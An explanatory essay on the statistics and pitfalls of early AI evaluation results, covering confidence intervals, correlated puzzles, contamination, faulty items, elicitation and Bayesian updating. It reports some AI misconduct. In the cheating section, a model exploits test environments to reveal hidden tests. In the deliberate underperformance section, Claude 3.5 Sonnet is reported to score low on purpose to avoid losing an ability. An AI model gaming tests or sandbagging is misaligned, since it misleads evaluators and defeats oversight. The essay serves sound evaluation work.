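A small number of tasks can show that one test-taker is much better than another, but rarely how much better. In the invented twenty-puzzle example, the scores are good evidence that the system beats people like these five at puzzles like these twenty, provided the puzzles are twenty separate problems and the laboratory didn't pick its best result out of many. The scores are far too weak as evidence to establish the "three times" figure.

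### The uncertainty in 18, 6 and 3

The system might solve 16 of another 20 puzzles of the same kind, or all 20. The laboratory wants to know the system's true success rate, the share of all such puzzles it would solve. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from the score, using a method whose ranges would contain the true rate in 95% of repeated tests.

A method published by the statistician Edwin Wilson in 1927 gives an interval of about 70% to 97% for a score of 18 out of 20. It keeps the true rates that would make a score of 18 unsurprising. A system with a true rate of 60% would solve 12 puzzles on average, with a standard deviation of 2.2, so a score of 18 would be 2.7 standard deviations too high. Wilson's method rejects any rate whose average is more than 1.96 standard deviations from the score, which rules out 60%. At 70%, the average is 14 and the standard deviation about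 2, so 18 is just close enough. The same reasoning gives the upper limit.

The standard deviation of the employees' scores is about 3.2. Dividing it by the square root of five gives 1.4, which is roughly how much the average would vary from one group of five to the next. The margin of error is a multiple of this variation. The multiple is about 2 for a large group but 2.8 for five people, because the standard deviation is itself estimated from only five scores. The average is therefore 6 plus or minus 3.9, or about 2 to 10.

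Dividing 18 by each end of that range gives multiples from under 2 to over 8, and this ignores any uncertainty in the system's 18.

The claim that the system is better is well supported. The highest plausible average for people like these is 10, which is below the system's lowest plausible score of 14. The laboratory could also compare results puzzle by puzzle, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends. Some puzzles are hard for everyone, and comparing the system with people on each puzzle removes the effect of this shared difficulty.

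The best employee solved 10 puzzles. In the worst case for the system, this employee solved both of the puzzles that the system missed, and the system solved 10 that the employee missed. Twelve tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 10 to 2 only about 4% of the time. If the employee solved neither of the puzzles that the system missed, the split is 8 to 0, and eight tosses would split that unevenly less than 1% of the time.

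### Why the usual formula fails on small tests

Miller wanted AI developers to report a margin of error with every score, which few of them did. For questions that are either right or wrong, the usual formula is:

interval = p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of questions answered correctly and n is the number of questions. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell curve.

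With only 20 puzzles, the normal approximation formula for a 95% confidence interval can give misleading ranges. For 18 correct answers, it gives 77% to 103%, although a success rate can't exceed 100%. For 20 correct answers, it gives 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that the system is certain to solve every puzzle. Wilson's method gives 84% to 100% for the same perfect score.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both faults in results from a real 20-question test of how well language models use tools. They also simulated thousands of tests with known true success rates. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, a popular alternative that repeatedly redraws the observed results at random, was also unreliable on small tests.

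Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one. The Bayesian method starts by treating every true success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the results. For 18 successes out of 20, both methods give about 70% to 97%. The Bayesian method's main advantage is that it extends easily to more complicated cases, such as comparing two systems. Its critics object that the starting assumption is arbitrary. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated cases in which the assumption was wrong, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the usual ones.

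Bowyer and colleagues disagree with Miller less than it seems, because they accept that the usual formula works with thousands of questions, and he suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. In his example, a test needs about 970 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-percentage-point difference between two systems. Under similar assumptions, with one attempt at each question, a 20-question test could reliably detect only a gap of about eight questions. If a rival laboratory's system scored 14 on the twenty puzzles, nobody could be confident which system was better.

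### Other puzzles, other people, other runs

Chance affects the comparison in three ways. The laboratory could have drawn different puzzles or recruited different people, and its system could have scored differently on another run, since many AI systems choose their answers partly at random.

Running the system again is usually the cheapest way to gather more data, but it reduces only the randomness between runs. Miller shows this by splitting the variance of a score, which is the square of its standard error:

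variance = (variation between questions + randomness between runs ÷ K) ÷ n

K is the number of runs on each question. Increasing n shrinks both terms, but increasing K shrinks only the second. Miller considers a case where the system's chance of success is spread evenly across questions, from 0% on the hardest to 100% on the easiest. For twenty puzzles, his assumptions give the following margins of error.

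| Runs per puzzle | Variance removed | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | ±4.4 puzzles |
| 2 | One third | ±3.6 puzzles |
| 6 | Five ninths | ±2.9 puzzles |
| Unlimited | Two thirds | ±2.5 puzzles |

Repeated runs help even less when a system is consistent. METR runs a model six times on each task. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 solved the mixed tasks half the time, even unlimited runs would remove only a third of the variance.

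A laboratory can easily fool itself by counting repeated runs on the same puzzles as new evidence. Suppose it ran its system ten times on the same twenty puzzles, got 18 right each time, and reported 180 successes out of 200. Wilson's method would then give an interval of 85% to 93%. But the ten runs contain no more information about other puzzles than a single run did, so the correct interval is still 70% to 97%. The laboratory would need 200 different puzzles to justify the narrower interval.

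Extra runs also don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from testing only five people. If the laboratory tested 50 people and found the same average and spread, the interval for their average would shrink to about 5.1 to 6.9, and the multiple would lie between 2.6 and 3.5. The laboratory could then defend the claim "three times as many of these twenty puzzles", though it would still apply only to these twenty.

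### Puzzles built on one rule

These calculations all assume that the puzzles are independent, meaning that once the system's overall success rate is known, success on one puzzle doesn't make success on another more likely. Puzzle-writers often break this assumption by reusing one rule with different colours or layouts. A system will probably solve either all of these versions or none, depending on whether it has found the rule.

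Related questions can make a score much less certain, even on a big test. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller accounted for questions sharing a passage, the standard error of a model's score was three times as large as the usual formula gave. For a set of 250 school mathematics questions, each asked in ten languages, a similar correction made the standard error nearly twice as large.

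In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured the same effect on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of each school mathematics question from a template. On tests of 100 problems, a small mathematics model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time.

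A standard formula from survey research estimates how many independent puzzles a test is worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of puzzles per rule, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results on puzzles that share a rule. Every puzzle counts in full if ρ is 0, but all the puzzles that share a rule count as one if ρ is 1.

Suppose the laboratory's twenty puzzles use only four rules, with five versions of each. Qiu estimated ρ at about 0.74 on GSM-Symbolic. At that value, the twenty puzzles provide as much information as 20 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.74), or about five, independent puzzles, and the interval for the system's success rate runs from just under 50% to 99%. But for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks grouped by software project, Qiu found a typical value of only about 0.04, which would make the twenty puzzles equivalent to about 17 independent ones.

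The laboratory therefore needs to estimate ρ, but four rules are too few for that. Qiu tried one common method, which resamples whole templates from the test. With ten templates, its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. Estimating ρ from a separate set of questions and widening the intervals accordingly raised this to 93%.

Developers of a familiar kind of model can often estimate ρ from earlier results. A new kind of system has no earlier results, and Qiu found that ρ varies between models even on the same test, so the laboratory would have to write extra puzzles. It should spend most of that effort on new rules, because doubling the number of problems per template from five to ten reduced the standard deviation in Qiu's data by only about 2%.

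### The best of ten checkpoints

A laboratory saves many checkpoints during training and may test several before announcing a result. Choosing the highest score favours lucky checkpoints as well as good ones, so it can overstate a system's ability even if nobody cheats. Suppose ten checkpoints each have a true success rate of 50%, and their results on the twenty puzzles are independent. Each will solve 10 puzzles on average, but the highest of the ten scores will average 13.4, or 67%. With a hundred such checkpoints, the highest score will average about 15.5.

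A checkpoint with a true rate of 50% would score 18 or more only about once in 5,000 tests, so picking the best of ten such checkpoints is unlikely to produce an 18. But if each of the ten had a true rate of 75%, the best would score 17.8 on average. An 18 that is the best of ten results is therefore about what checkpoints that normally solve 15 would produce, and the interval of 70% to 97% no longer applies to it.

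These figures probably overstate the problem for checkpoints from the same training run. Such checkpoints tend to succeed and fail on the same puzzles, so their scores differ less by chance, and picking the highest inflates the result less. However, Qiu warns that developers who compare many candidates on small tests can mistake noise for progress. On 100 problems from ten templates, two candidates can differ by ten points or more by chance.

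The solution is to choose a checkpoint with one set of puzzles and then test it once on a fresh set. In the example with a true rate of 50%, the chosen checkpoint's average score would fall from 13.4 to 10. The same precaution makes sense when a laboratory has tried several harnesses or reported the best of several runs.

### Three successes against six

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which reports that an early checkpoint finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint had finished it in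 6 of 10.

The newer checkpoint succeeded twice as often, in 6 of 10 attempts against 3 of 10, but chance could easily produce such a difference. By Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, dividing the nine successes at random between two groups of ten attempts would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. Wilson's intervals for the success rates are 11% to 60% for the early checkpoint and 31% to 83% for the newer one.

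A result like this doesn't show that the checkpoints were equally good. Bowyer and colleagues point out that Fisher's test is too conservative with small samples. Their Bayesian method, applied to the same scores, gives a probability of about 90% that the newer checkpoint has the higher success rate on this attack.

AISI's second reason for considering the newer checkpoint stronger is that it completed another simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the early one never completed it. If the early checkpoint also had ten attempts at Cooling Tower, a test that combines both simulations gives a probability of about 7% for a difference this large by chance. AISI is therefore probably right about which checkpoint is stronger, but these numbers are poor evidence that the newer one is twice as good.

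AISI would need about 40 attempts by each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 30% and 60%. Those attempts would all be on one simulated network, so they could not show whether the improvement extended to others. Counting completed steps gives more information per attempt than counting only complete successes. The early checkpoint averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 and never finished.

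### A time horizon that rests on five tasks

METR tested an early version of the same model in March 2026 and estimated that its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, was "at least 16 hours". According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, the 95% interval runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, so the upper limit is more than six times the lower one. AISI estimates that the time horizons METR measures have been doubling about every four months. At that rate, the interval covers nearly a year of progress.

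METR's test has 228 tasks, but the interval is still this wide because only five of them take a person 16 hours or longer. To locate a horizon, METR needs tasks that the model often fails as well as tasks it usually completes. It can learn very little from dozens of ten-minute tasks about whether a strong model's success rate falls to half at 15 hours or at 50.

METR had already run into this problem with Claude Opus 4.6. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the model's interval as 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could change an estimate of about 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20.

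The interval for Mythos Preview lies entirely inside the one for Opus 4.6, but METR may still be able to tell the models apart. If both attempted largely the same tasks, comparing their results task by task could separate them better than comparing the two intervals. METR believes it could use its tasks to identify a much more capable model, though it has too few tasks of this length for precise comparisons.

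AISI's time horizons for cyberattacks have a similar problem, because they depend on only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. By Wilson's method, six successes on six different tasks are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 61% to 100% on tasks of that kind, and running the same six again would not narrow the range.

Adding long tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. Lee reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can spare a month. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds tasks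 that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original set. The interval of 8.5 to 55 hours therefore describes the older test. Longer tasks should help METR find where strong models begin to fail, but when METR estimates a task's length instead of timing people, an error in the estimate causes an error in the horizon.

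## Why can the first results on a new system mislead?

First results can mislead because a score may reflect something other than the ability testers want to measure, such as leaked answers, badly written questions or cheating. Adding more puzzles of the same kind would repeat the problem and only shrink the margin of error around the wrong score. This makes these errors harder to correct than the inflated score that comes from picking the best of many checkpoints, which one fresh test can correct.

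A laboratory that announces the first result on its own system has probably spent months fixing anything that lowered the score, and has had less reason to look for anything that raised it unfairly. Its errors are therefore more likely to inflate the score. Outside testers, who may have had only a few days with the system, are more likely to get a score that is too low.

### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a system's training data. Developers train large language models on enormous amounts of public text and code, so a test posted online may well be included, even if the developer doesn't want it to be.

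OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives evidence that models remembered material from a benchmark. The benchmark has 500 problems from public software projects, and a model has to change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each problem and its official solution, and had it question three other models to find out what they remembered. Gemini 3 Flash, prompted with only a problem's ID, reproduced details of the description and the official fix, including line numbers. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning drew on release notes that were not part of the problem.

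Practice puzzles can contaminate the test results even of a system that knows nothing about the world. Suppose the laboratory in the invented twenty-puzzle example wrote a program that generates puzzles from 300 rules, then used it to make both ten million training puzzles and the twenty test puzzles. Even if none of the twenty appeared in training, the system would have practised each rule about 33,000 times with other colours and positions, while the five employees would be meeting every rule for the first time. The laboratory could truthfully say that the puzzles were new and that its system knew no facts about the world, although most of its score of 18 came from practising the rules.

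Whether a training method counts as contamination is sometimes debatable. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) discloses that its network trained on the worked examples from the test puzzles, but ARC Prize does not consider this a leak. ARC Prize would expect an overfitted network to drop to about 10% or less on hidden puzzles, so it took the verified score of 32% as a sign of real ability.

The best check for contamination is a set of fresh puzzles written by someone who has seen neither the training puzzles nor the program that generated them. *PotARCin* (2026) introduces 50 handmade puzzles, partly because o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 had reportedly trained on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. However, it can only estimate their difficulty as somewhere between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, so a model could score lower on them simply because they are harder than ARC-AGI-1. Testing people on both the old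 and new puzzles would help, because a drop in the system's score without a similar drop in people's scores would point to contamination.

Hiding the name of a test is a weaker precaution. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), researchers concealed the names of the benchmark and its games. The paper warns that a model could still recognise a public ARC-AGI-3 game from how it looks and behaves, so near-perfect scores on the public games don't extend to the hidden ones.

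Even secret puzzles can leak during testing. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *ARC Prize 2025* that their semi-private puzzles carry this risk, because testing a commercial model means sending the puzzles to the company that runs it. An outside tester could avoid the problem by running the laboratory's system on a computer the laboratory doesn't control.

### Unintended cues

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans became famous for answering arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. A commission of experts found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask questions they didn't know the answers to, and Hans nearly always failed. He had been watching the questioners, who unknowingly made a tiny movement when he reached the right number of taps. More tests by people who knew the answers would only have strengthened the false impression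 that he could do arithmetic.

Machines can pick up cues in much the same way. In 2019 Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues described an image program that recognised horses partly by a photographer's tag, which appeared on many of the horse pictures in its collection. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the program classified the car as a horse.

Puzzle-solving networks can also depend on inputs that their scores don't reveal. The Tiny Recursive Model receives an identifying label with each puzzle. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* reports that one version scored 40% with the correct labels and 0% when researchers replaced them with blank or random ones but kept the same grids.

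This is not cheating, because the label doesn't contain the answer and is a deliberate part of the design. ARC Prize found the same arrangement in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, on which the smaller network builds. When that network answers a question, it receives only the new grid and the label, so it has to learn during training which rule goes with which label. The score of 40% is still genuine, but it doesn't measure whether the network can look at three examples and work out the rule on the spot, as a person would.

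Testers can look for such cues by removing information that a solver should need. The laboratory could delete the worked examples from its twenty puzzles and run the system again. If the system still solved 12, it would have to be using something else, such as the size of the answer grid or the order in which the puzzles appeared.

### Faulty items

A test can also reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the problem description, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail.

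This kind of fault lowers scores, but it can give an advantage to a model that saw the original solution in training, because the model may remember the name. OpenAI found that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen in training, and concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the test.

OpenAI therefore recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then also audited this benchmark, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. If that estimate is right, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 70%, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks.

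Some of those passes occur because certain tests check only part of what the task asks for, so an incomplete solution can pass. The engineers who reviewed the tasks considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while OpenAI's AI-assisted review put the figure at 4.1%.

The audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only problems that a model had often failed. This helps find tests that are too strict but is poorly suited to finding ones that are too lenient, so testers should also examine a sample of the successes. The laboratory could have two outsiders solve all twenty puzzles without a time limit and compare their answers with the official ones. If the outsiders agree with each other but not with the official answer, the puzzle is probably faulty.

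Ambiguous puzzles could also widen the gap between the system and the employees. If two rules fit the examples, a system that has practised on puzzles from the same program may have learned which rule the program tends to use, while the employees have to guess.

### Cheating

A system can also get credit for a task without solving it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

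METR had a more serious version of this problem in June, when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. It caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

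| How METR could treat the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not published |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and the upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

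METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which may underestimate a model that could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with skills it didn't show. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. A model may also cheat more on tasks it finds hard, and then the remaining tasks would not be a fair sample.

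METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

The main check for cheating is to read the record of what the system did, starting with its most surprising successes. A clean record is only moderately reassuring. METR worries that if future models show much less bad behaviour, they may have learned to hide it.

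A puzzle system with no knowledge of the world, and no concept of cheating, could still learn to exploit errors in its scoring program. If it receives a reward whenever the program accepts its answer, it will learn to produce whatever the program accepts. If a bug made the program accept blank grids for some types of puzzle, a system that had mostly learned to submit blank grids could get a very good score.

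### A tested version that differs from the released one

The model that makes headlines can differ from the one that people get to use. In December 2024, ARC Prize announced that a preview of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on 100 semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and 87.5% with far more computing power. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, had scored 5% on the benchmark.

In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), ARC Prize called o3's score a genuine breakthrough but did not think o3 was an artificial general intelligence, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. ARC Prize also disclosed that OpenAI had trained the tested version on 75% of the public training puzzles. It had not tested a version without this training, so it could not tell how much the training had helped.

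The preview generated 6 samples per puzzle for the lower score and 1,024 for the higher one. ARC Prize has revised its cost estimates several times as OpenAI published new prices. Its latest estimates are $2,680 for the 6-sample run and $456,000, or $4,560 per puzzle, for the 1,024-sample run. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

The press coverage made stronger claims. Bennett and Perrier (2025), in *AI reaches human-level performance on general intelligence test*, reported that o3 scored 85%, level with the average person. But they also wrote that almost everything about o3 remained unknown, and that its release would give a better idea of whether it was as adaptable as an average human.

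The preview scored at least 82.8% on the public evaluation puzzles, on which online workers had averaged 64%, so a claim of human-level skill at these puzzles would have been reasonable. The headline went further by presenting the puzzles as a test of general intelligence.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported much lower scores on the same semi-private set.

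| Version | Setting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Preview, December 2024 | 1,024 samples per puzzle | 87.5% |
| Preview, December 2024 | 6 samples per puzzle | 75.7% |
| Released model, April 2025 | Medium reasoning | 53% |
| Released model, April 2025 | Low reasoning | 41% |

OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the one first tested. It had less computing power available, and OpenAI had adapted it for chat and other products and had not trained it directly on ARC puzzles. Because these changes happened together, the scores don't show how much each one mattered. The released model scored less than 3% on ARC-AGI-2.

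The way testers count missing answers also affects the score. At the medium setting, the released model answered only 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. Its score would have been only 60% even if it had solved all seven. At the high setting, it answered just 37 puzzles and got 82% of them right, close to the preview's result. ARC Prize kept this figure off its leaderboard because the model tended to finish easy puzzles first.

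Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, argue that even o3's score of 87.5% on ARC was not evidence of general intelligence. In their view, a solver can handle any ARC puzzle by combining a few basic operations and testing each combination on the worked examples before answering. They attribute o3's score to trying huge numbers of combinations, and point out that for most problems in life, people can't test their solutions in advance.

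They are right that the puzzles allow this, but their account of how o3 worked was partly guesswork, because OpenAI had not published its method. ARC Prize was also speculating, although it denied that the scores came from brute force alone. The preview reached 75.7% with only 6 samples per puzzle, but this doesn't rule out mass trial and error, because those samples used about 335,000 tokens (pieces of text) per puzzle.

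The best check is to repeat the test on the released version, with settings that ordinary users can choose. Until then, an announcement should specify the checkpoint, the computing cost and any training on similar items.

### Instructions and answer formats

A new system may fail puzzles it could easily solve because it can't read the test's instructions. Its design may also rule out the usual way of taking a test. According to ARC Prize, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model can only handle puzzles whose labels it saw in training. A tester who gave the trained network a new puzzle might conclude that it can't generalise at all, but the method requires training it on that puzzle's examples first.

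An unfamiliar answer format can have a similar effect. *Augur* (2026) describes three language models that judged product and policy decisions by choosing one of five actions. They scored between 54.5% and 72.7% with the prompt from the finished product. With a more general prompt, they often gave answers outside the five, and their accuracy collapsed. One model that had trained on the product's format did best with the familiar prompt and worst with the general one. With only 11 cases, the exact percentages mean little, but a complete collapse is hard to attribute to chance.

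Testers can catch both problems by starting with tasks that are almost impossible to get wrong, such as copying a grid. If the system fails those, its score on the real puzzles probably reflects a problem with the instructions or the format. Testers can also count invalid answers separately from wrong ones.

### Elicitation

Even a system that understands the task may need help to do its best. Providing this help, called elicitation, takes time, and testers often have little time before a release. METR spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time tuning the harnesses for two of the models in its original time-horizon study, and did less tuning for the others.

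In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models on 139 questions that require skills such as web browsing and reading files. He ran each model with three harnesses: a simple loop of reasoning and acting, one that plans before acting, and one that divides the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 percentage points depending on the harness, and was lowest with the simple loop.

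A software fault nearly hid this result. It interrupted many runs with the two more elaborate harnesses, and when Starace counted those runs as wrong answers, the gap was only 14 points. Even without the interrupted runs, the comparison is imperfect because the simple loop had a somewhat different set of tools.

Testers can't assume that a strong model will do well with whatever harness they have. Opus gained more from the elaborate harnesses on the harder questions than Anthropic's smaller models did, although Starace had expected more capable models to depend less on their harness. GPT-5.5's accuracy, however, varied by only 6 points. Starace also cites earlier research in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differed by a similar amount.

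Results also depend on how much computing a test allows. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks at Britain's AI Security Institute. They allowed ten to a thousand times as many tokens as usual and up to 999 submissions per attempt at a task. The larger budgets substantially improved results in mathematics, cybersecurity and several other areas. Newer models usually reached higher scores with these budgets, so a small fixed budget may hide a growing share of the progress between generations.

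More elicitation doesn't always make a comparison fairer. In one condition that McFadyen and colleagues tested, the model received feedback on whether each submission was correct and could then try again. That is a reasonable way to find out what a determined user could achieve, but a person who had only one attempt would be at a large disadvantage compared with the model.

Extra help can also be expensive. Chollet and colleagues describe a harness that raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. McFadyen and colleagues recommend showing how scores change with the amount of computing, which would let readers see whether a model was still improving when the test ended.

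### Deliberate underperformance

A system might also do badly on purpose. In 2024 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test. The model did much worse after reading a document that said its arithmetic ability would be removed if it scored high.

To underperform deliberately, a system has to understand that it is being tested and what will follow from the result, so a system that has learned only puzzles is unlikely to do it. Even without that understanding, a system could learn to fail if failure brings a reward. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe designed their adaptive test to prevent this.

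One check is to train the system briefly on similar tasks, rewarding each correct answer. If its score rises sharply after very little practice, it probably had the ability already. The original score was then too low, whether the system had been holding back or only needed to learn the answer format.

### Causes and checks

| Cause | Usual effect on the score | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Too high | Use fresh puzzles from an independent writer, and give them to people as well |
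| Unintended cues | Too high | Remove information that a solver should need |
| Faulty items | Too low if the scoring is strict, too high if it is lenient | Have experts review both failures and successes |
| Cheating | Too high if testers count it as success, possibly too low if they count it as failure | Read the records, and report the score under each treatment |
| A special version of the system | Too high for the version people can use | Test the released version with ordinary settings |
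| Instructions the system can't read | Too low | Start with trivially easy tasks |
| An unfamiliar answer format | Too low | Allow practice, and count invalid answers separately |
| A weak harness or a small computing budget | Too low | Try several harnesses, and show scores at different budgets |
| Deliberate underperformance | Too low | Train briefly with rewards for correct answers, then test again |

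## How far should an early result change one's mind, and what should be tested next?

How far an early result should change one's mind depends on how likely each explanation was beforehand and how well each fits the result. In the invented twenty-puzzle example, a reader who first gave the new system a 5% chance of broad ability could reasonably raise that to about 16% after seeing the score of 18. One more well-chosen test could then raise it to about 70% or cut it to about 4%.

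### Three explanations for a score of 18

The system may have broad ability, meaning it can learn and solve many kinds of unfamiliar problems. It may be good at puzzles like these and little else. Or the score may come mostly from a fault in the test, such as leaked answers or lenient scoring.

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising probabilities. For each explanation, it uses the starting probability, assigned before anyone saw the score, and the likelihood, which is the chance of such a high score if the explanation is true. Statisticians call the starting probability a prior, but it is unrelated to the priors in Chollet's formula.

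probability afterwards = starting probability × likelihood ÷ the total of these products for all explanations

The starting probabilities and likelihoods below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Explanation | Starting probability | Likelihood | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad ability | 5% | 0.8 | 0.040 | 16% |
| Narrow skill | 65% | 0.1 | 0.065 | 25% |
| Fault in the test | 30% | 0.5 | 0.150 | 59% |

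The probability of a high score if there is a fault is only 0.5, because some faults lower scores. The high score triples the probability of broad ability, but a fault becomes the most probable explanation because it was initially six times as probable as broad ability and makes a high score fairly likely.

Now suppose the laboratory gives the system a new kind of test. The system would pass with a probability of 0.8 if it has broad ability, 0.1 if it has a narrow skill and 0.05 if the first score came from a fault. A pass would raise the probability of broad ability to about 70%, and a failure would lower it to about 4%. A pass would be much stronger evidence than the original score of 18, because it would multiply the odds of broad ability by about 12, compared with about 3.5 for the original score. However, the overall chance of a pass is only 18%, so the system will probably fail.

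The next table changes the starting probability of broad ability and keeps the other two explanations in the same proportion to each other.

| Starting probability of broad ability | After the 18 | After also passing the new test | After failing it instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 30% | 1% |
| 5% | 16% | 70% | 4% |
| 20% | 47% | 92% | 16% |
| 50% | 78% | 98% | 43% |

A sceptic who starts at 1% and an enthusiast who starts at 50% can both follow the rule and still disagree after two successes.

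The probability of broad ability also depends on the likelihoods. If the laboratory trained its system on puzzles of this kind, a narrow system would score 18 more often than one time in ten. Raising that likelihood to 0.5 makes the probability of broad ability only 8% after the first result. With the original numbers, ruling out every fault in the test would make it 38%.

### Which test to run first

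A follow-up test is useful if the explanations predict different results.

| Follow-up test | If the system has broad ability | If it has a narrow skill | If the test was faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh puzzles of the same kind | High score | High score | Much lower score |
| The same rules in a new format | Small drop | Probably a large drop | Low score |
| Unrelated tasks | Success on many | Failure on nearly all | Failure on nearly all |
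| Learning curves from matched experience | Quick progress on many kinds of task | Quick progress only on similar puzzles | Slow progress |
| A proper human baseline | Still ahead of most people | Still ahead on these puzzles | Ahead only while the fault remains |
| Independent replication | Same result | Same result | Different result, unless the fault is in the puzzles |

The first follow-up test should use new puzzles, because a fault is the most probable explanation at this stage. An outsider should write and score them. Suppose the system would do well on them with a probability of 0.9 under broad ability, 0.85 under narrow skill and 0.1 under a fault. Failure would raise the probability of a fault from 59% to 91%. Success would cut it to 14%, but would leave narrow skill at 52% and broad ability at 34%. Hundreds more puzzles of the same kind would hardly help to distinguish narrow skill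 from broad ability.

To help distinguish general ability from knowledge of how grids behave, the laboratory could keep the same hidden rules but present the tasks as rows of symbols, after letting the system practise the new format on trivial examples. A system that had learned only how grids behave would probably struggle, although a large drop in its score could also mean that its design can't handle the new input.

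Unrelated tasks, such as card sorting and simple games, would best distinguish broad ability from narrow skill. If the system passed the fresh puzzles and then a test of unrelated tasks, the probability of broad ability would rise to 82%, using the probabilities given earlier. This calculation assumes that, under each explanation, passing one test doesn't change the chance of passing the other. If the same faulty program scored both tests, the second pass would be much weaker evidence.

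Learning curves take longer to collect, but they are the most direct evidence of how efficiently a system learns. A proper human baseline does little to distinguish between the three explanations. The laboratory needs it to support its comparison with humans, but could postpone the expense until the earlier tests have gone well. Replication comes last only because outsiders should ideally repeat the whole series of tests, not just the original twenty puzzles.

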